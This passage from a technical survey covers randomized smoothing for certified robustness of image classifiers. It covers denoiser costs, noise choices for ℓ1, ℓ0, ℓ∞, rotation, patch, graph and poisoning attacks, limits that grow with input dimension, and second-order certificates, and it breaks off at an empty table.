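Adding a denoiser to a pretrained classifier avoids a one-time training run, but every vote then takes more computation. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 GPU. At that speed, the 100,000 copies they used take about two minutes per image, compared with about 10 seconds for standard smoothing without a denoiser on the same type of GPU.

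The difference is larger on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one image and 11 seconds to classify them with a 50-layer network. The denoiser thus makes each vote about 50 times as expensive, and 100,000 votes would take over an hour and a half. (Carlini and colleagues state a time of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32, which would mean four hours for 10,000 copies. It agrees with the other measurement if it refers to a whole batch.)

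The successors differ sharply in what they add to this:

- DensePure, at 400 diffusion passes per copy, would take about 61 hours to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies at the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured. A reduced setting with 20 passes would take about three hours.
- DiffSmooth with ten added noise vectors per copy would take about 100 seconds longer than single-step denoising, an increase of less than a fifth.
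- The multi-scale method took 20 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on average, compared with 14 for a single noise level, in tests by Sun and colleagues with 10,000 copies on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Images that needed all three noise levels took 42 seconds.

Ordinary predictions also need the denoiser. At the ImageNet speed above, PREDICT would take nearly six seconds with 100 votes and almost a minute with 1,000.

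## Which kinds of noise protect against which kinds of attack?

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness to perturbations within an ℓ2 ball around the input. An attacker can easily avoid this guarantee by changing three pixels, rotating the image or adding mislabelled examples to the training set. Smoothing can protect against these attacks too, if the randomness suits the attack.

### The general recipe

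The first proof of the Gaussian radius used the shape of the noise only to find the worst classifier. With any other noise, the argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a noise distribution and estimate p_A, the top class's probability under that noise.
2. For a given change δ, consider every classifier that gives the top class probability p_A around x. Find the lowest probability that any of them gives it around x + δ.
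3. If this lowest probability still exceeds one half, δ is safe. The certified region is the set of all safe changes.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, solve step 2 for noise where the ratio of the old density to the new one takes only a limited number of values. They divide the possible noisy inputs into regions where this ratio is constant. The worst classifier assigns these regions to the top class in descending order of ratio, as in the Neyman–Pearson proof. This version of the argument also works for discrete data.

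For continuous noise, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extend the proof by slopes. Let s(q) be the fastest rate at which any region that holds a share q of the noise can gain probability as the input starts to move. The other classes start with a combined share of 1 − p_A, and they can't reach one half within the distance

R = ∫ dq / s(q), with q running from 1 − p_A to ½.

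For Gaussian noise, s(q) is φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, and the integral gives the familiar σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) replaces step 2 with a calculation that is easier to automate. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of their density ratio. The user first bounds the divergence that a permitted attack can create between the old and new noise. The user then solves an optimization problem to check whether any vote within that divergence of the observed one would change the top class. The problem's three unknowns are the vote shares of the top class, the runner-up and everything else.

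Yang and colleagues found that the radii from this method were too loose in practice for non-Gaussian noise. The method is exact with hockey-stick divergences, but these can be hard to compute.

### Laplace and uniform noise for ℓ1 attacks

Laplace noise suits the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because the density for each value is proportional to exp(−|t|/λ). A perturbation δ therefore changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ). The combined probability of the other classes, initially 1 − p_A, can grow by at most the same factor. It therefore stays below one half for every δ with ℓ1 norm below

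R = −λ log(2(1 − p_A)).

Yang and colleagues credit this formula to Teng and colleagues (2019).

Uniform noise, which adds an independent draw between −λ and λ to each value, has an even simpler certificate. The noisy copies fill a cube around the input, and a perturbation shifts the cube. At most a share ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the old cube lies outside the new one. In the worst case, the top class loses all of that share, which gives the radius that Lee and colleagues derived:

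R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

The table compares the ℓ1 radii for noise with the same standard deviation σ, in units of σ. (The Gaussian ℓ2 radius is also valid in ℓ1, because the ℓ2 length of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 length.)

| Noise | p_A = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

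Uniform noise gives the largest radius for close votes and the smallest for decisive ones. Yang and colleagues explain the result for close votes using the Wulff crystal, a shape from the physics of crystals. They prove that when the top class barely wins, the best noise has density contours shaped like the Wulff crystal for the attack's norm, which is a cube for ℓ1 and a sphere for ℓ2.

The theorem does not cover decisive votes, but uniform noise still outperformed Laplace noise in the experiments. On ImageNet in 2020, uniform noise certified 49% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10. A trainer can make up for the cap on the radius by choosing a larger λ, and networks evidently still perform well enough with it.

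Even so, certifying a radius of 4 requires λ above 4, which is far larger than the pixel range of 0 to 1. With λ = 4, seven out of eight noisy values fall between −3 and 4. Every original pixel value is equally likely to produce any given value in that range, so these noisy values contain no information about the image.

### Removing the randomness

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, avoid this waste and remove the sampling error as well. Instead of adding noise, their method draws a threshold for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. For example, a value of 0.60 becomes 0.675 with a threshold of 0.35 and 0.40 with a threshold of 0.80. With a threshold above 1, it becomes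 0.5, which the network can learn to read as "unknown". (This version is for λ of at least 0.5. Smaller values of λ use several thresholds per pixel.)

An attacker who changes one value by |δᵢ| alters the network's input only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The chance of any alteration is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). No class's vote share can change by more than this, so the radius is λ(p_A − p_B).

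The sum of the probabilities is a valid limit even if the thresholds for different pixels depend on one another, so one random number can set them all. The method fixes an arbitrary offset for each pixel in advance, adds the same random number to every offset, and wraps the result around at 2λ. In an image with 256 levels per value, only 2λ × 255 settings of that number matter. Running the network once for each setting gives the exact vote shares, so the certificate is deterministic, with no failure probability and no abstentions caused by sampling. The certificate assumes that the attacked image is also stored in whole steps, as image files are.

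The guarantee for ordinary uniform noise can fail if pixels share the same noise. In Levine and Feizi's counterexample, two pixels always receive the same noise, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the classifier outputs "yes" when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels out in this comparison, so moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) reduces the share of "yes" votes from 100% to zero. The formula for independent noise would allow a change of at most 40 percentage points.

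The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each ℓ1 radius, in percent, for networks trained only on noisy images.

| Method | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| Deterministic thresholds | 63 | 51 | 43 | 34 |

At the highest noise level tested, the deterministic method runs the network about 3,100 times per image instead of 100,000, which cut certification time from 13.4 seconds to 0.41. The comparison with uniform noise slightly favors the deterministic method, because it leaves out a training penalty on disagreement between clean and noisy outputs that helps uniform noise more. With that penalty, certified accuracy at radius 4.0 is 27% for uniform noise and 36% for the deterministic method. Levine and Feizi did not settle whether a similar scheme exists for other norms.

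### A few changed pixels

Lee and colleagues defend against ℓ0 attacks, which change a few values by any amount, by randomly replacing values in the image. Each value stays the same with probability *a* and otherwise becomes one of the other possible values at random.

To see how the certificate works, suppose the noise flips each pixel of a black-and-white image with probability 0.2, and the attacker changes one pixel. Half of all possible noisy images show the original colour at that pixel. Their total probability is 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

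If p_A is 0.9, the worst-case classifier assigns the whole first half to the top class, which accounts for 0.8 of the probability. The remaining 0.1 comes from the second half, where the attack makes probabilities four times as large. After the attack, the top class has at least 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the prediction stays the same.

With two changed pixels, the noisy images fall into three groups, which show both original colours, only one, or neither. The groups have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 before the attack, and 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64 after it. A p_A of 0.9 now guarantees the top class a probability of only 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30 after the attack, so the certificate fails. Certifying one, two or three changed pixels requires a p_A above 0.875, 0.969 or 0.992, respectively.

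Gaussian noise can also certify robustness to ℓ0 attacks, since changing r pixels from black to white has an ℓ2 length of √r. If the network rounds each noisy pixel back to black or white, a σ of 0.59 flips 20% of the pixels, as in the example. But the Gaussian formula requires a p_A of 0.954 to certify one pixel and 0.991 to certify two. The Gaussian certificate is looser than the discrete one because it must hold for classifiers that use the exact noisy values, while the discrete certificate covers only classifiers that receive the rounded values.

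On black-and-white MNIST images, with the same network, the discrete formula certified 54% of images against three changed pixels, and the Gaussian formula certified 27%. On ImageNet, random replacement certified 54% of images against one changed colour value and 18% against seven, while Gaussian noise certified 37% and 14%. Computing the thresholds for ImageNet-sized images took about four days for each combination of *a* and number of changes, but the thresholds can be reused for any network.

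*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) hides pixels instead of replacing them. The base classifier receives a small random selection of pixels, with the rest marked as missing, so an attack can affect a vote only if the selection includes an altered pixel. If the classifier receives 40 of 784 pixels and 8 are altered, the selection includes none of the altered pixels with probability 0.656, and the attack can change at most 34.4% of the votes. A class with a p_A of 0.85 then keeps at least 50.6% of the votes, so the prediction cannot change. With 9 altered pixels, the guaranteed share falls to 47.3%, which is too low to guarantee a majority.

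Marking pixels as missing gave half of the MNIST images certificates for at least 8 altered pixels, compared with 4 for random replacement. On ImageNet, the median was 16 pixels with missing pixels and 1 with random replacement. The likely reason is that a network can ignore a pixel marked as missing, but has to infer which values are genuine when some are replaced at random.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates usually start from ℓ2

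An ℓ∞ attack can change every value in an image slightly. If the image has d values and none changes by more than e, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most e√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore also certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

An ℓ2 guarantee implies only a small ℓ∞ radius for images. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, or 2.3 steps out of 255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it becomes a third of one step, and no other 8-bit image lies within that distance. Covering a one-step change to every value of the ImageNet image requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5.

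Uniform noise over a cube protects against ℓ∞ attacks much less well than Gaussian noise, even though the ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube. In high dimension, moving a cube slightly along every axis at once removes most of its overlap with its old position. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, uniform noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00014, about a fortieth of what Gaussian noise certifies.

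Yang and colleagues show that the Wulff crystal for ℓ∞ is a complicated many-sided solid, which makes it hard to sample from. In high dimensions a sphere does nearly as well, and noise with spherical contours also performed best in their CIFAR-10 tests. They prove that if the certificate uses only p_A, no noise can beat Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks by more than a constant factor. The radius such a certificate guarantees must therefore shrink as images get larger.

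### Rotations, brightness and volume

Some changes are large in every norm but have only a few parameters. For example, adding 0.2 to every value of a 224 by 224 image changes it by 78 in ℓ2 norm, but the change has only one parameter. *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer et al., 2020) therefore randomizes the parameters of the transformation instead of the pixels.

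For a rotation, the smoothed classifier turns the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common prediction. If the attacker has already turned the image by 10°, every random angle shifts by 10°. This is the Gaussian problem in one dimension, so the certified angle is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 20° and p_A = 0.93, the certified angle is about 29.5°.

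The argument requires two transformations in a row to equal a single one whose parameter is the sum of their parameters. Brightness shifts satisfy this as long as no pixel reaches its limit, and so do changes in audio volume on a logarithmic scale. Rotations of digital images do not quite satisfy it, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Rotating a picture by 10° and then by 20° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°. A valid certificate must bound that difference and account for it, for example by adding ordinary pixel noise.

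On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues certified 28% of images against rotations of up to 30° in either direction. They also certified robustness to translations and, for the first time, to volume changes in audio. A rotation certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image and then perturbs its pixels unless it accounts for both changes.

### Adversarial patches

A patch attack can change every pixel within a small area, as a sticker on a road sign would. Random ablation could certify against it as an ℓ0 attack, but this doesn't make use of the altered pixels being next to each other. If a classifier is given 128 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, scattered at random, 97% of the possible selections include part of a 5 by 5 patch. If the 128 pixels instead form a vertical band 4 pixels wide, the patch overlaps only 8 of the 32 possible bands, or 25% (counting bands that wrap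 around the edge).

The certificate needs no sampling because there are few enough bands to classify them all. A patch can switch at most 8 votes from one class to another, so a top class that leads by 25 votes to 7 still wins by at least 17 to 15, regardless of the patch's position or content. Levine and Feizi's 2020 patch defence, which they count among the earliest deterministic versions of smoothing, works this way, by limiting how many base predictions the corrupted area can affect.

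### Graphs and molecules

Lee and colleagues' certificate applies to any fixed-length list of discrete symbols, including text tokens. They tested it on molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain chemical substructure is present. The base classifier was a decision tree that uses each feature at most once, so they could compute the exact worst case. With one feature changed, the general certificate's lower bound on the predicted probability was on average 0.36 below the exact worst case, because the general certificate has to allow for every possible classifier.

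A graph, such as a social network, is also a list of yes-or-no values, one for each pair of nodes that an edge might connect. But real graphs are sparse. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and 1,500 edges, flipping every value with probability 1% would delete about 15 edges and add nearly 5,000. Smoothing a graph therefore requires separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges.

The certificate then differs for added and deleted edges. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 80% and adds each missing one with probability 0.01%, and p_A is 0.9. The worst-case calculation certifies the prediction against up to seven deleted edges but only two added ones. An edge that the attacker adds survives the noise 20% of the time and can reveal the attack. A deleted edge is harder to detect because the noise would have deleted it 80% of the time anyway.

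### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. Smoothing still applies if we treat the whole training set as part of the input and the training procedure as part of the classifier. Each vote then comes from a model trained on a newly randomized copy of the data.

In a two-class problem where some training labels may be wrong, the randomization flips each training label with probability q. Each label that the attacker flips adds (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new noise distributions. Lowering the top class's probability from p_A to a tie requires a divergence of at least −½ log(4p_A(1 − p_A)), so the f-divergence method certifies the prediction when the attacker's flips add up to less than this.

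With q = 0.4 and p_A = 0.99, each flipped label adds 0.081 toward the 1.61 needed for a tie, so the prediction is safe against 19 flips. The exact worst-case calculation would certify a little over 30. With q = 0.1, each flip adds 1.76, so the method certifies none. Useful protection therefore requires a learner that still works when 40% of its labels are wrong.

Training thousands of models usually takes too much computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by using linear regression as the learner. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the weights are enough to bound the vote under random flips. For attacks that insert or delete whole examples, Levine and Feizi split the training data into separate parts and trained one model on each, so that each inserted or deleted example affects only one vote. This certificate is also deterministic.

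Other work targets backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training data make the model respond to a hidden trigger in later inputs. *CRFL* (2021) addresses these attacks in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates. It adds noise to the model's parameters and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to certify robustness.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines these kinds of randomness. The method draws a random subset of the training data, adds noise to the features and labels, trains a model, and applies it to a noisy copy of the test input. The certificate has separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input.

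A direct Neyman–Pearson calculation would have to consider an enormous number of possible subsets, so Rose and Oprea group them, for example by how many poisoned examples they contain. They bound the divergence within each group and average the bounds, weighted by each group's probability.

For example, suppose 50 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random draws. About 9.5% of the models receive at least one poisoned example, so an attacker who can alter those examples without limit may change up to 9.5% of the vote. The weighted average limits the change to about 1.9% if the attacker leaves the labels and test input unaltered and moves each example's features by at most half a standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise.

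Rose and Oprea report the first certificates against norm-limited poisoning for this mixture of random subsets and Laplace, Gaussian or uniform noise. They also describe two other recent approaches. Saxena and colleagues (2026) use the noise already present in differentially private training, and Gosch and colleagues (2026) certify graph networks with linear programming, without smoothing.

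## How does the certifiable radius depend on the input dimension?

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) does not contain d, the number of values in the input, so at a given σ and p_A the ℓ2 radius is the same for a thumbnail and a large photograph. The ℓ∞ radius it implies is R/√d, which shrinks as d grows if R stays fixed. But larger images may tolerate more noise, which would raise R, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks only if R grows more slowly than √d.

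### The ℓ2 radius that an ℓ∞ budget requires

An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ radius of e if its radius is at least e√d. The table lists the ℓ2 radius required for ℓ∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Its last two rows give the σ that Gaussian smoothing needs for 8/255. One row assumes that the classifier returns the same class for all of the usual 100,000 samples, which gives the maximum radius for that sample size, 3.8σ. The other assumes that p_A is known to be 0.9.

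| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ2 radius for 1 step | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| ℓ2 radius for 2 steps | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| ℓ2 radius for 8 steps | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| σ for 8 steps, unanimous vote | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| σ for 8 steps, p_A = 0.9 | 1.4 | 9.5 |

Smoothing can certify some images at the CIFAR-10 radii. The best specialized training certifies roughly a quarter of images at 8 steps, judging by its results at radii 1.5 and 2.0. For 2 steps, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports certifying 62.6% by combining smoothing with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The published results it compares against, which don't use smoothing, range from 45.9% to 54.0%. The 62.6% result used σ = 0.12, so an image counted only if f labeled at least about 99.985%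 of its noisy copies correctly.

The ImageNet radius for 8 steps, 12.2, is harder to certify. At σ = 3.2, a guess from a single noisy value about whether it was originally black or white is right only 56% of the time. Keeping σ at 1.0 would instead require about 3 × 10³⁴ samples.

### Can a different noise distribution do better?

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, but three groups published theorems in early 2020 that largely rule out similar guarantees from other noise distributions for ℓp norms with p above 2, including ℓ∞. (For finite p, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes.) Cohen and colleagues had suspected in 2019 that other distributions might give such guarantees for general ℓp norms.

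In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value. For a broad class of such distributions, they prove that when p is above 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls with the input dimension d at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞, this rate is 1/√d.

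The exponent comes from averaging. Suppose the attacker raises every value by e, and the worst-case classifier averages the difference between the noisy input and x over all d values. If each draw has standard deviation σ, the average has standard deviation σ/√d, and by the central limit theorem it is close to normal for large d, whatever the shape of the original noise. If the classifier answers c_A whenever this average is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, then c_A has probability p_A before the attack and loses its majority once e exceeds that threshold.

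For large d, no certificate based on p_A alone can give an ℓ∞ radius much above σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, and Gaussian noise already achieves that. A perturbation that raises every input value by e has an ℓp norm of e × d^(1/p), so the limit for other norms is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) × d^(1/p − 1/2). An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same σ and p_A, the limit is 7 times smaller for ℓ∞ and 2.6 times smaller for ℓ4.

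### How much noise an ℓ∞ guarantee requires

The averaging argument leaves open whether noise that is correlated across pixels might escape. Blum and colleagues close this gap by allowing any noise distribution. They ask how large the noise must be if every base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by more than m is to be safe against changes of up to e per value. For ℓ∞, their answer is that the variance of the noise, averaged over the values, is at least

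(e²d / 800) × (1 − m)/m².

The variance must therefore grow in proportion to d. The proof has three main steps:

1. Shifting the noise by a permitted perturbation can't change the probability of any event by more than m. If it did, a classifier built around that event could lead by more than m at x and be tied at the shifted input.
2. Take one such perturbation, of length L, and cut the line along it into intervals of length L. The shift carries each interval onto the next. Intervals far out hold almost no probability, and the total rise on the way from there to the fullest interval is at most m, so no interval can hold more than m. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/m intervals.
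3. Moving every value up or down by e stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has length e√d. At least d/2 patterns of this kind, some of which may leave part of the image alone, are at right angles to one another and have a length of this order. The noise has to spread out along all of them. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared spreads add up, so the squared length of the noise grows as d², or d per value.

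The noise also can't be concentrated in a few pixels. Blum and colleagues show that 99% of the values need a variance of this order by removing the noisiest value, applying the argument to the rest, and repeating.

They conclude that for high-dimensional images the noise will eventually dominate the useful information. How soon depends on the constants, which they did not try to optimize. For 8 steps on ImageNet and a lead of 0.5, their inequality requires an average standard deviation of only about 0.6, a level at which networks still work tolerably well, whereas Gaussian noise needs 18. The theorem shows how the required noise grows, but on its own it doesn't rule out a useful certificate at ImageNet's size. (They also conclude that independent noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme draws are far more common than under a Gaussian. This doesn't follow, because their inequality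 has to hold at only one threshold, and a sufficiently wide Gaussian satisfies it.)

### Noise that changes with the input

The third theorem also covers smoothing schemes that use a different noise distribution at every input. Yang and colleagues call a scheme useful if it meets two conditions. The robustness condition requires any class with a probability of at least ½ + s at some input to keep a probability of at least ½ at every input within the certified radius. The accuracy condition requires any two inputs at least 1 apart to remain distinguishable, meaning that some classifier's vote shares differ between them by at least a fixed amount.

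Smoothing maps each input to a distribution over noisy copies of it. The distance between two distributions is their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The robustness condition keeps the distributions of nearby inputs close together, and the accuracy condition keeps those of distant inputs apart. A useful scheme must therefore roughly preserve distances, and a property called cotype limits how well any map can do this.

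A walk that takes one step of length 1 along each of the d axes, forwards or backwards at random, ends at an ℓ∞ distance of only 1 from its start. In the space that contains the clouds, d steps of comparable size with random signs typically end at a distance of order √d or more. Any map from inputs to clouds must therefore stretch some distances about √d times as much as others. As a result, some inputs only about 1/√d apart have clearly different clouds, so the certified ℓ∞ radius can be at most of order 1/√d.

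For p ≤ 2, the theorem limits the radius to a constant, so ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d. Gaussian noise reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, for every p ≥ 1. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls the resulting obstacle the "ℓ∞ barrier" and lists a 2020 paper by Hayes among the works that establish it.

### Is there a curse in ℓ2 as well?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021), extend the negative results to the ℓ2 norm and to a much larger family of distributions, those symmetric about the origin. Their headline is that the certified radius scales as 1/√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates one of their bounds as

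R < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹( p_A / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) ),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the length that the noise stays below with probability p. The small constant comes from a margin for the error in estimating p_A.

The √d arises because the noise has to protect against changes in every direction at once. If the noise has typical length N, its squared length is divided among d perpendicular directions, so its standard deviation along at least one of them is at most N/√d. An attacker needs to move the input only a few of these standard deviations along that direction to overcome the noise.

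For Gaussian noise, however, N is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the bound is roughly 5σ at any dimension. With p_A = 0.9, it is 5.1σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ for ImageNet, about four times the actual radius of 1.28σ. The bound declines as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, so that each pixel gets less noise as the image grows. Standard smoothing fixes the noise per pixel, and its ℓ2 radius does not decline.

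For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), Yang and colleagues derive an ℓ1 radius of 2dλ(p_A − ½), where d is the input dimension. At a fixed λ, this radius grows with d only because the standard deviation σ of the noise also grows in proportion to d. In terms of σ, the radius is about 3.5σ(p_A − ½), the same as for uniform noise.

### What the theorems rule out

These results all concern certificates that use only the class probabilities under one noise distribution per input. Like the tightness result for Gaussian noise, they limit what such a certificate can prove, not how robust a particular network is. A method that collects more information about f can exclude some of the worst-case classifiers, and the next section covers several attempts to do this.

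Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for two classes. It extends to the usual multi-class certificates because these bound the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up separately. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a certificate that considered all the classes jointly could do better.

### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

The limits are proportional to σ, so they constrain the radius only if σ can't grow with the size of the image. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize in the large version but not in the small one.

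They also prove a precise version of the claim. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on small images with noise level σ. A classifier for images twice as wide and twice as high can add noise of level 2σ, average each 2 by 2 block of pixels, and pass the result to the original base classifier. Averaging four independent draws halves their standard deviation, so the base classifier receives a small image with noise level σ, as it did originally. The vote shares are therefore unchanged, and because the noise level added to the input has doubled, the certified ℓ2 radius doubles too.

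Doubling the width and height doubles both R and √d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius, R/√d, stays the same. The construction cancels the curse of dimensionality but doesn't increase this radius. Averaging leaves the attacker's ℓ∞ budget unchanged, since if every pixel can change by up to 8 intensity levels, so can the average of any block. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore limited by the noise that the classifier can tolerate on the reduced image.

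On ImageNet, a certificate for 8 steps at σ = 3.2 would require a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Averaging blocks of 8 by 8 pixels turns each 224 by 224 copy into a 28 by 28 image with σ = 0.4. A base classifier that used these averages would have to tell apart 1,000 classes in such images. A network that received all the pixels might do better, because averaging discards fine detail.

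Blum and colleagues in effect tested the resolution argument under ideal conditions when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy were similar at all three sizes. They cite this as support for their theorem, which ties the ℓ∞ radius to σ/√d. The result equally supports Cohen and colleagues, because σ doubled without much loss of accuracy. However, enlarging an image adds pixels but no new content, so each original detail covers more pixels, which helps it survive the noise.

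The effect is weaker on real datasets. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, ImageNet networks certified 37% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, compared with 22% for CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Larger images therefore seem to help. But √d is seven times larger for ImageNet, so the ℓ2 radius would also have to grow sevenfold to keep the same ℓ∞ radius. CIFAR-10 networks certified 43% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while even SmoothAdv certified only 17% on ImageNet at 3.5, seven times that radius. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) makes the stronger claim that ℓ2 radii do not increase on large datasets despite the higher dimension.

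The resolution argument is consistent with all the theorems. The theorems of Kumar and colleagues and of Blum and colleagues allow a constant ℓ∞ radius if σ grows with √d. Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition prevents σ from growing, because it applies to *every* pair of inputs at a distance of 1, including two photographs that differ only in one pixel value, black in one and white in the other. The condition seems stricter than necessary for a large photograph, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild, since a classifier can fail to distinguish black from white at any single pixel and still classify the photograph correctly.

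Block averaging is a simple form of dimensionality reduction, and Blum and colleagues suggest combining smoothing with stronger forms, such as principal component analysis or autoencoders. The possible gain depends on how far an image can be compressed before its class becomes unclear.

### Classes that lose ground as noise grows

Raising σ also makes accuracy unequal across classes, which average accuracy does not show. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that smoothing shrinks decision regions, the sets of inputs that a classifier assigns to each class, and that this shrinkage causes the inequality.

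Smoothing shrinks a class's region when other classes surround it. Suppose f assigns a class to a ball of radius 20 in the space of CIFAR-10 images and gives every other input a different label. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical length of 13.9 and is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, so a noisy copy of an image at distance t from the centre lands at a distance of about √(t² + 13.9²). Most copies stay inside the ball only if t is below 14.4, so the smoothed classifier's region has a radius of 14.4 instead of 20. Above σ = 0.36, most copies of even the central image land outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier no longer predicts the class for any input.

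This effect depends on dimension because the noise's typical length is σ√d. For an ImageNet-sized input, the same ball would disappear at σ = 0.05. A half-space doesn't shrink, so smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged. Compact classes therefore lose part of their region to the classes around them. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.0. Mohapatra and colleagues' result suggests that some classes lose more accuracy than others.

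Training on noisy copies does not necessarily solve the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent objectives, since f is trained to label noisy copies correctly, while the user wants g to label the original images correctly. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with one class always at 0 and the other at −1 or 1, and all three positions are equally common. The classes are trivial to tell apart without noise. With σ = 1, however, the second class is the more likely source of every noisy value, even 0, where its probability is 55%. A network that learns perfectly from noisy copies will therefore always predict the second class, and so will the smoothed classifier.

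## Can more information or adaptive noise prove a larger radius?

σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is the largest radius a certifier can prove from p_A alone. To prove a larger one, it has to measure something else about f or adapt the noise to each input.

### The slope of the vote

The top class's probability has the steepest possible slope, φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, when f is the worst-case half-space. If the measured slope at x (the length of the gradient) is lower, f cannot be that half-space, and the true radius must be larger. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently worked out how much larger.

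The new worst case comes from the same kind of argument as before. Let t be a point's distance from x in the direction of the attack. The opponent who designs f now has to match two numbers, p_A and the slope, and the best strategy is to assign c_A wherever the density ratio lies below some straight line in t. The ratio grows exponentially with t, and an exponential curve can lie below a straight line on only one interval. The region labeled c_A is therefore a slab between two parallel boundaries, with x inside. If the slab runs from a to b, in standard deviations from x, then

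Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p_A and φ(b) − φ(a) = σ × slope,

and the certified radius is rσ, where r solves Φ(b − r) − Φ(a − r) = ½.

The radius is largest at zero slope, where the slab is centred on x, and equals the standard radius at the maximum slope, where the rear boundary is infinitely far away. The table gives both radii in units of σ.

| p_A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
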